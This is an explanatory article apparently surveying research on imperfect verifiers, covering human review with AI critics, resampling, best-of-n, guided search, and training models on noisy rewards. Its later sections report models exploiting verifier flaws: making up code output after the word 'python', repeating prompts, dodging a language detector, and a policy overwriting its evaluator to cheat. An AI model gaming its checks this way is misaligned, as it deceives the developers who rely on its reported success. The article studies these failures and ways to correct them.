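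Some over-reliance is tolerable if the assistant is accurate enough. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a judgment against a defendant who hadn't responded. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped more than the accepted mistakes hurt. Reviewers with the assistant generally did better than unaided reviewers or the assistant alone.

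### When the critique feeds a reward

If developers train a model on raters' verdicts, the share of correct verdicts is not the right measure of a critic's value. Suppose an unaided rater approves 95% of correct programs and 60% of buggy ones, and a critic's help lowers those rates to 85% and 25%. If nine programs in ten are correct, the share of correct verdicts falls from 89.5% to 84%, because the critic leads the rater to reject more correct programs than buggy ones.

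Yet $J$, the gap between the two approval rates, rises from 0.35 to 0.60. Verdicts made with the critic's help therefore separate correct programs from buggy ones more clearly, and could be a better training reward even though more of them are wrong.

That benefit depends on which programs trigger the false alarms. If the false alarms are random, they mostly add noise. If the critic regularly flags correct programs for lacking some unnecessary safety check, the policy can earn more reward by adding the check everywhere. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which could make the trained model worse. They didn't train a model on labels made with a critic's help, because the experiment would have been too expensive, so their results don't show whether catching more bugs leads to better code.

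## Choosing among answers with a weak verifier

Developers can also use a verifier without training on its verdicts. In resampling, the model writes new answers until the verifier accepts one. An imperfect verifier accepts some wrong answers, and more attempts don't change how often it does so.

### How accurate an accepted answer is

Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. Write TPR (the true-positive rate) for the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and FPR (the false-positive rate) for the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, so $J$ is TPR minus FPR. A single attempt produces a correct answer that passes with probability $p\cdot\text{TPR}$, and an incorrect answer that passes with probability $(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$. The accuracy of an accepted answer is therefore

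$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

With $p=0.3$, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, these probabilities are 27% and 21%, so an accepted answer is right 56% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that an answer passes, but they don't change the chance that an accepted answer is right.

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/FPR. Here that ratio is 3, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 9 to 7. The ratio is greater than 1 whenever $J$ is positive, so on a single question an accepted answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked sample.

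Verifiers with similar values of $J$ can produce different gains. The AceMath reward model and the language-model verifier in the earlier table have similar $J$ values, but on a question with $p=0.3$, 93% of the answers AceMath accepts would be right, compared with 52% for the language-model verifier, because AceMath accepts far fewer incorrect answers. As *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) points out, a system with many candidate answers can tolerate losing some correct ones if those it accepts are reliable.

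Extra judges help in the long run only if they raise TPR/FPR, the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for incorrect ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared a single verdict from a language-model judge with a majority vote of nine verdicts, each from a judge drawn at random from a pool of eight. On MATH-500, the vote raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of incorrect answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so TPR/FPR fell. A third of the incorrect answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, and voting reinforced the mistake. The share of problems solved barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote accepted fewer incorrect answers and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question.

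The number of attempts matters when it is small. If each attempt passes with probability $s$, and the system submits nothing when no answer passes, Iyengar shows that its success rate after $N$ attempts is the accuracy of an accepted answer times $1-(1-s)^N$. In the example, $s=0.48$, so the success rate is 27% after one attempt and 41% after two, compared with 30% for a single unchecked answer.

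Iyengar found this loss in an AI agent that repairs real software. When the agent had only one attempt, filtering it through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the agent could not try again. The best policy was to skip the verifier when the agent had one attempt, use a lenient threshold when it had two, and use a stricter one when it had four or more. Submitting an answer even when the verifier rejects them all would also avoid the loss.

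### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. Suppose instead that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs $c$ and no answer is worth 0. Submitting an accepted answer with accuracy $A$ pays only if

$$A>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

At 56% accuracy, submitting answers does more harm than good on average once the harm from a wrong answer exceeds about 1.3 times the benefit of a right one. Using the verifier is still better than submitting an unchecked answer. But it does harm if it leads developers to submit answers when they would otherwise have abstained or asked a person.

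Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem with two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The few tests that come with each task served as the verifier. They counted a program as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in extended versions of the collections. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

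Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. For some models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. These models could not match GPT-4o by resampling, however much computation they used.

Iyengar's results seem to conflict with those of Stroebl and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Using programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, Iyengar measured the share of *incorrect* programs that pass, or the false positive rate (FPR), and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that are incorrect, which also depends on how many incorrect programs a model writes. For example, if the tests accept every correct program, a model that is right 10% of the time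 with an FPR of 5% will have 69% of its passing programs correct, while a model that is right 90% of the time with an FPR of 30% will have 97% correct.

Error rates measured on one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another's. When the verifier is a reward model, adjusting its threshold for each model can help. On MATH-500, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the incorrect answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one at the same threshold. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models passed more of the larger model's incorrect answers.

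Stroebl and colleagues then looked for the best limit on the number of attempts. They generated 200 programs per HumanEval task and submitted the first one to pass, or nothing if none passed within the limit. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. These results exclude the cost of computation.

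On a single task, the chance that an accepted program is correct doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it. But tasks differ in difficulty, and on easy ones the model usually writes an accepted program early. If a model is still trying after several rejections, the task is probably hard, and a program accepted at that point is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this effect using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves these 87% of the time and the others 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of incorrect ones. The following figures are calculated from those values.

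| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Accuracy if the program passes | Submitting pays if a wrong program costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 42% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% | 0.6 |

(The last column takes the value of a right program as 1.)

If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the model should stop after two attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that in mathematics, too, answers that passed the verifier only after many attempts were more often false positives.

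The best limit on attempts is sometimes higher. When wrong programs did little harm, the Code Llama models benefited from many more attempts, because their share of false positives rose slowly. The experiments used tests written by people, which never rejected a correct program, but tests written by a language model could reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

### When the highest scores are the least reliable

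Many verifiers give each answer a score. Developers can accept the first answer that scores above a threshold, or use best-of-n, which samples $n$ answers and takes the one with the highest score. As $n$ grows, the chosen answer comes from a smaller share of answers at the top of the score range, so accuracy depends more on how often those answers are correct.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyse this with the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold changes. A threshold that accepts everything gives the point where both rates equal 1, and stricter thresholds move towards zero. For a given question, the curve and $p$ together determine the accuracy of best-of-n at every $n$. If the curve starts at zero with slope $m$, accuracy approaches

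$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)}$$

as $n$ grows. This is the accepted-answer formula with TPR/FPR measured at the strictest thresholds. (If some correct answers score higher than any incorrect answer can, the limit is 100%.)

Three hypothetical verifiers show how much the strict end of the curve matters. At a lenient threshold, all three have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, as in the earlier example, but they differ in which answers get the highest scores. The table gives the accuracy of best-of-n for a question with $p=0.3$, assuming that scores within each band carry no further information.

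| Answers in the top band of scores | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate top band | 30% | 43% | 53% | 56% | 56% |
| 30% of correct answers, 1% of incorrect | 30% | 44% | 59% | 84% | 93% |
| 1% of correct answers, 5% of incorrect | 30% | 42% | 49% | 36% | 12% |

With two answers, the three verifiers' results are within three percentage points of each other, so a small test could hardly distinguish them. With 64 answers, the results range from 12% to 93%. From $n=23$ onwards, the last verifier does worse than a single unchecked sample, even though its $J$ is 0.6 at the lenient threshold.

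Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of answers that developers can test, there are other verifiers that give almost exactly the same results up to that number but whose accuracy eventually approaches zero or 100%. Small tests mostly measure how the verifier treats ordinary answers, which shows little about how it treats the highest-scoring ones. Measuring how it treats those directly takes many labels, because a threshold with a false positive rate of 1% accepts on average only one in 100 incorrect answers.

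If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that higher scores always indicate a greater chance of being correct, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ never falls as $n$ grows. Accepting the first answer that scores above a suitable threshold is then at least as accurate as best-of-$n$ for the same average number of answers. But even then, early results can't show whether accuracy will stall or approach 100%.

Dorner and colleagues observed this divergence in practice. On one school mathematics question from GSM8K, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy with up to three answers, but their accuracies diverged with more. Across the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few answers but not with more.

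Accuracy can decline when incorrect answers have more variable scores than correct ones. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and incorrect answers. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones the larger spread, the best incorrect score eventually overtakes the best correct one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate that this happens at about

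$$n^*=e^{d^2/2},\qquad d=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, $n^*$ is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, $n^*$ is about 3,000. Most systems would never generate that many answers, so a verifier can have this fault without its developers seeing the effect.

Declines seem to be rare with real reward models. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. The few failures at the top of the score range all occurred in code generation.

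In a controlled test on MATH-500, Gui and colleagues hid the question from a reward model called Tulu and showed it only the answers. Accuracy peaked when the model chose among four answers per problem and was 6 points lower when it chose among 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). When the model could also see the question, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline.

### When a guided search discards every valid path

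A verifier can also guide a solution while the model is still writing it. In beam search, the model proposes several next steps, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the search continues only from the best ones. This avoids wasting computation on hopeless attempts. But if the verifier ranks every valid partial solution too low, the search discards them all, and no later check can recover a correct answer.

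*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares guided search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models. One type of verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. The paper measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one completed solution was right.

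With a single completed solution, guided search did better than plain sampling. On GSM8K, the step verifier raised coverage by more than 20 points. But plain sampling improved faster as the number of solutions grew. It was ahead of the step verifier's search with 16 solutions and led by about 5 points with 32. On the harder MATH problems, plain sampling overtook search with the outcome verifier at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

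The losses were generally larger on harder problems, where a guide would be most useful. The next table gives the difference in coverage between guided search and plain sampling for DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points. For the last column, the generator and verifiers were trained without level 5 problems.

| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
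|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome verifier, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Step verifier, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Step verifier, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome verifier, the model had produced valid partial solutions at every step, but at some step the verifier discarded all of them. This risk adds up over a long solution, so a search with a 95% chance of keeping a valid path at each of ten steps has only a 60% chance of keeping one to the end.

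The comparison favored guided search in one respect, because it matched the number of completed solutions rather than the amount of computation. Guided search used more computation, since it considered eight candidate steps for every one it kept. However, coverage counts a method as successful if any of its solutions is correct, even if nobody has identified which one. That is the right measure if an exact checker, such as a proof checker, examines the results. A user who needs one answer still has to choose among the solutions, perhaps with the same weak verifier, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether plain sampling would keep its advantage in that case.

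Yu and colleagues found that relying less on the verifier helped. They chose partial solutions at random, giving better odds to those with higher scores. This raised the share of selection steps that kept a valid path by about 2 points on GSM8K and by up to 12 points on unfamiliar MATH problems. They didn't report how much it improved the final answers.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) multiplies the model's own probability for an answer by the verifier's score raised to a power $\alpha$. When errors in the score are small, the distortion they cause grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the paper recommends a smaller $\alpha$ for a less trusted verifier.

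### Backtracking from a bad step

Another remedy is to let the search undo its steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect step verifier can contain enough information to guide a search well, even when the usual way of using it fails.

In their example, the model writes strings of the letters "a", "b" and "c", and all strings without a "c" are equally good. Suppose the verifier's score is 10% too high for every partial string ending in "a". A system that picks one letter at a time then chooses "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 10,000 letters, the expected number of "a"s is almost five standard deviations too high, so the output looks quite unlike a fair sample.

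The VGB method moves randomly among partial answers by adding a piece or deleting the last one. It adds a piece with a probability proportional to the model's probability for that piece times the verifier's score for the longer answer. It deletes the last piece with a probability proportional to the verifier's score for the current answer.

The score of a partial answer therefore affects both how often the search enters it and how often it backs out. If the verifier overrates a partial answer, the two effects cancel in the long run, so how often VGB ends at a given complete answer depends only on the model's probability for that answer and the answer's final reward.

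Rohatgi and colleagues prove this assuming that the final reward is exact and that each intermediate score is within a fixed factor of the true value, which is the average final reward if the model continued from there. VGB then comes as close as desired to the ideal distribution in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. A run may end on an unfinished answer, so the system may need to repeat it, which raises the total to roughly the cube of the length. A refinement reduces this to the square.

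A verifier that gives a valid partial answer a score at or near zero violates the first assumption. Without an exact final reward, VGB can't reach the ideal distribution, although a weaker guarantee still limits how much it underweights good answers. Backtracking protects against errors made along the way, but if a weak verifier also scores the finished answer, it can still accept wrong answers.

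The experiments were small. On strings of 32 brackets, VGB matched the ideal distribution better than step-by-step selection did, and needed fewer calls to the model than sampling complete answers until one passed. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB produced a more faithful range of lengths than step-by-step selection and about the same variety of data types. These gains mostly required more computation. None of the experiments used the mathematical problems on which Yu and colleagues found that guided search fell behind.

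## Training a model on a weak verifier's verdicts

Filtering a model's answers doesn't change the model. But when a verifier's verdicts serve as the training reward, each mistake the verifier accepts can increase the model's chance of making similar ones. Whether the damage builds up depends on the kind of errors the verifier makes.

### Random errors and the sign of J

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A verifier with random errors might accept 30% of wrong answers, regardless of the question or the wording of the answer.

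Correct answers earn $1-\rho^-$ on average and incorrect ones earn $\rho^+$, a gap of $J$. Group-based training methods such as GRPO divide rewards by their standard deviation, so a correct answer's advantage exceeds an incorrect one's by an average of

$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{s(1-s)},\qquad s=\rho^++Jp$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy and $s$ the share of its answers that pass. In the simplest model that Rad and colleagues analyse, with one right and one wrong way to answer a question, accuracy changes at a rate proportional to

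$$\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so accuracy rises when $J$ is positive, stays the same when $J$ is zero and falls when $J$ is negative. If both error rates are 25%, $J$ is 0.5, and a model with 50% accuracy learns half as fast as it would with a perfect verifier.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the tests' verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

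| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

With $J$ only slightly below zero, training destroyed almost all of the model's ability. Part of that loss may instead come from the length limit, because a failing model can write answers that exceed it and automatically score zero.

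At $J=0.3$, false positives harm learning more than false negatives do, and the formula may explain why. At 13% accuracy, a verifier whose only errors are false negatives accepts 4% of answers, while one whose only errors are false positives accepts 74%. The first verifier's verdicts vary less, so dividing by $\sigma$ gives a larger gap, 1.55 compared with 0.68. In groups of eight answers, the size used in the experiment, the gaps are closer to each other, about 0.75 and 0.60, because the first verifier accepts no answers in most groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Above 50% accuracy, random false negatives slow learning more than false positives do.

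Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate": as long as $J$ is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change where it ends. That holds only without a KL penalty. With one, accuracy settles where

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\;e^{J/(\beta\sigma)}$$

a condition that follows from a formula used by El Mansouri and colleagues, with $p_0$ as the starting accuracy. At $\beta=1$, a model that starts at 30% approaches 100% with a perfect verifier. If both error rates are 25%, it stops at 54%, however long training lasts. Halving $\beta$ raises that to 77%. In each case the model still ends up better than it started.

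Some models tolerate far more noise than others. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on a share of the questions. As Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though $J$ is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

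### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the model produces answers with that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly. The verifier accepts all of these answers and one in 16 of the wrong ones, or another 5% of all answers, so $J$ is 0.94. If the verifier's errors are random, a wrong answer that passed once will usually fail the next time, and training will favor correct answers. If the verifier always accepts the same wrong answers, they get the same reward as correct ones. Training that makes both more likely by the same factor then ends with 80% correct answers and 20% accepted mistakes.

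The result can be much worse than that, because it is easier to learn one trick that works on every question than to learn how to solve each one. Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where they could compute the true reward exactly and add errors of their choosing. They trained two models for 500 steps and then gave them 500 new problems.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
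|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

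The two keywords had different effects because the models learned the behaviour that usually goes with each word. With "Certainly", they wrote the word before mostly correct working. Once nearly every answer passed, the rewards no longer differed and learning stopped. With "python", the models wrote code-like text and then made up the code's output. The same patterns appeared across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

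The "python" error did almost no harm when it occurred only half the time. The models stopped exploiting it, and training was nearly as good as with an exact verifier. A likely reason is that a wrong answer with the keyword then passes 50% of the time, so the trick earns less reward than answering normally once the model's ordinary answers are right more than half the time. When the error occurred 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen seemed to be collapsing at first but began to recover after about 100 steps.

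### Why the error rate misleads

Egashira and colleagues then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared in the starting model's answers and what they call its conditional advantage, the average advantage an exact verifier would give answers containing it. The conditional advantage is negative if answers with the phrase tend to be worse than others.

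| Phrase the verifier always accepts | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with good answers led to a plateau. Phrases associated with bad answers caused collapse if they were common at the start. If they were rare, they mostly had no effect, because training on correct answers removed them before they could cause collapse.

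When the last phrase was the trigger, the verifier initially accepted at most about 15% of wrong answers, so its $J$ was roughly 0.85 or higher. Yet the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. OLMo still reached 87% when trained with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random and had a $J$ of only 0.5.

Reducing a verifier's error rate can make the trained model less accurate. The verifier that accepted numbers close to the right answer allowed both overestimates and underestimates. When the researchers removed half of that range, so that it allowed only one or the other, the initial false-positive rate fell but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors probably push the model steadily in one direction.

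A very low $J$ can also be harmless. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so its $J$ was close to zero at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

The effect depends on the model as well as the verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other models did not affect it.

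Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for accepted mistakes to gain ground on correct answers. Let $g_C$, $g_H$ and $g_N$ be the changes to the model's parameters that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted mistakes and rejected answers, and let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are mistakes. That share grows when

$$(g_H-g_C)\cdot(g_C-g_N)+q\,\lVert g_H-g_C\rVert^2>0$$

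The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted mistakes even more. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so mistakes that are already common tend to become more common.

Accuracy doesn't always fall when mistakes make up a growing share of accepted answers, because the verifier may also be accepting more of the model's answers. In one simulation, accuracy rose when mistakes initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up 50%. The verifier's reward increased in all three cases.

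### What happens with real verifiers

Researchers have seen similar failures with verifiers whose errors nobody planted. These examples come from the survey by Gupta and Joshi.

| Source of the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| A language-model judge | 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock phrase |
| Another language-model judge | 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed |
| A model built to score reasoning steps, used to score whole answers | Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% |
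| A program evaluator that the policy could overwrite | The policy cheated 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of problems |

A judge's accuracy gives some warning of whether training on its verdicts will make a policy worse. In a study by Yan and colleagues that the survey summarises, judges with 81% accuracy or less pushed a policy below its starting point, while judges with 92% or more improved it. If half of the answers used to measure accuracy were correct, 81% would correspond to a $J$ of 0.62. Random errors at that level would only slow learning, so the judges' errors were probably systematic. These thresholds come from one study and may not apply to other tasks or policies.

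Above that level, more accuracy may add little. The trained verifier xVerify is far more accurate than a common rule-based checker, but it improved the resulting policy by only 0.8 points.

Some systematic errors are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), another study in the survey, trained a model with the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Of the starting model's programs, 15.3% passed these tests but failed a larger set, though only about half of those programs were actually wrong. Training with the weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.2. Wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps. The model probably can't reuse a gap in one task's tests on other tasks, as it could a phrase that works everywhere.

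*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that public tests flagged 82% to 91% of wrong programs. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. Almost every answer it rejected was wrong, but it accepted nearly everything, so its $J$ could be no higher than 0.13.

### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness, even though such rewards have a $J$ of zero and shouldn't teach it anything. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen gained much less on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

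Gupta and Joshi describe a dispute over the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change an answer's probability. They argue that clipping amplifies the model's existing habits, and that Qwen's habit of reasoning in code happens to work well on these problems.

Other researchers suspect that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

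A third group argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and that the model's strength matters more, and also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question remains open. For now, a higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen2.5-Math model is weak evidence that its verifier supplied useful information.

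### Correcting the gradient

If developers know the error rates, they can try to undo the noise during training. A backward correction replaces each verdict $r$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\rho^+}{J}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to a single answer. The corrected score averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, but computing it requires both error rates, and it becomes very noisy when $J$ is small. The earlier judge accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, so an accepted answer scores +5 and a rejected one −5. These scores have a standard deviation of about 5, while the averages for correct and incorrect answers differ by only 1. For the judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, the standard deviation is about 0.5.

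Estimating $J$ also takes more labelled answers as $J$ shrinks. A bound from El Mansouri and colleagues implies that about 630 correct and 630 incorrect labelled answers are enough to estimate a $J$ of 0.59 to within 20%, with 95% confidence. For a $J$ of 0.1, the number rises to about 22,000 of each.

Ordinary group-based training cancels this correction, because shifting or rescaling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore used two variants, one that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards and one that divides by an estimate of the true reward's standard deviation.

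In the first variant, with the same error rates for every question, the corrected objective is the uncorrected one with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta J$, all multiplied by $1/J$. Developers could get the same updates by raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. They can use the correction to work out how far to change these settings, but it doesn't recover information that the verifier lost.

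The next table shows results for this variant with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, where the researchers added random errors at known rates.

| J | No correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 74.3% | – |
| 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

The correction helped at every noise level. With Llama-3.2-1B at $J=0.7$, corrected training reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training on exact rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. Noisy rewards can't contain more information than exact ones, so the advantage must come from the changed training settings or from chance.

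With real reward models, whose error rates had to be estimated, accuracy on mathematics rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, it rose by 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

The gains from the second variant are less certain. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction and 79.1% with it. A partial version, which corrected the rewards but kept the ordinary division, reached 72.8%. The researchers take this as a sign that both parts are necessary. But by their own algebra, the partial version leaves every advantage unchanged, so its 3.7-point drop, which is larger than the full correction's 2.6-point gain, probably reflects variation between training runs.

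*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also derives a forward correction, which requires only the false-negative rate. It weights the verdicts so that the average update points in the right direction. For example, if each accepted answer gets a weight of $\rho^-$ and each rejected answer $-(1-\rho^-)$, correct answers average zero and incorrect ones average $-J$. For the weak judge, the weights are +0.4 and −0.6, and incorrect answers average −0.1. The weights stay small because the correction doesn't divide by $J$.

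Developers can estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers a rule-based checker rejects, so the estimate can be updated as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

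The forward correction didn't help in an experiment by Zhu and Kang, also covered in the survey, even when it used the true error rates. They replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. On an affected question, the checker rejects the right answer and accepts a mistake the model often makes, so $J$ is negative there even if it is positive overall. A correction based on the overall rates can't reverse the signal for those questions alone. Only rechecking the reference answers fixed the problem.

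According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), these corrections take error rates as input, but dealing with systematic errors requires knowing their pattern. Neither correction can separate an exploitable false positive from a correct answer, because the two earn the same corrected reward. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested either correction against such errors.

Developers can also discard doubtful verdicts. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026) compared noise correction with a method that updates the model only on selected answers, testing both under five kinds of verifier error. The selective method was 1.6 to 2.0 points more accurate in every case, including when two verifiers made correlated errors. It used about 40% of the answers, while noise correction used more than 80%.

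### How often a trusted check is needed

A trusted verifier may take too many resources to run on every training step but still be practical on some. Egashira and colleagues alternated an exact verifier with their faulty ones. When the faulty verifier alone would have made training plateau, using the exact verifier on every tenth step meant training was only delayed. With the "python" error, training still collapsed at that frequency, though a little more slowly. Using the exact verifier on every second step prevented the collapse.

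Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The weak verifier halved the resources needed for checking, but it accepted almost everything, so nearly all the learning took place on the steps with an exact check.

Developers who never run a trusted check may not notice the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't tell from the training record, including every answer, verdict and gradient, whether accepted answers contain mistakes, because the record would be the same if all of those answers were correct.

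Moya and colleagues therefore audited some of the accepted answers. Their correction updates the model to make the mistakes found in audits less likely, but leaves out any part of the update that would change how often answers pass the verifier. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the probability the mistakes lose goes to correct answers.

They tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject.

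| Accepted answers audited | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% |
| All | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers by the end.

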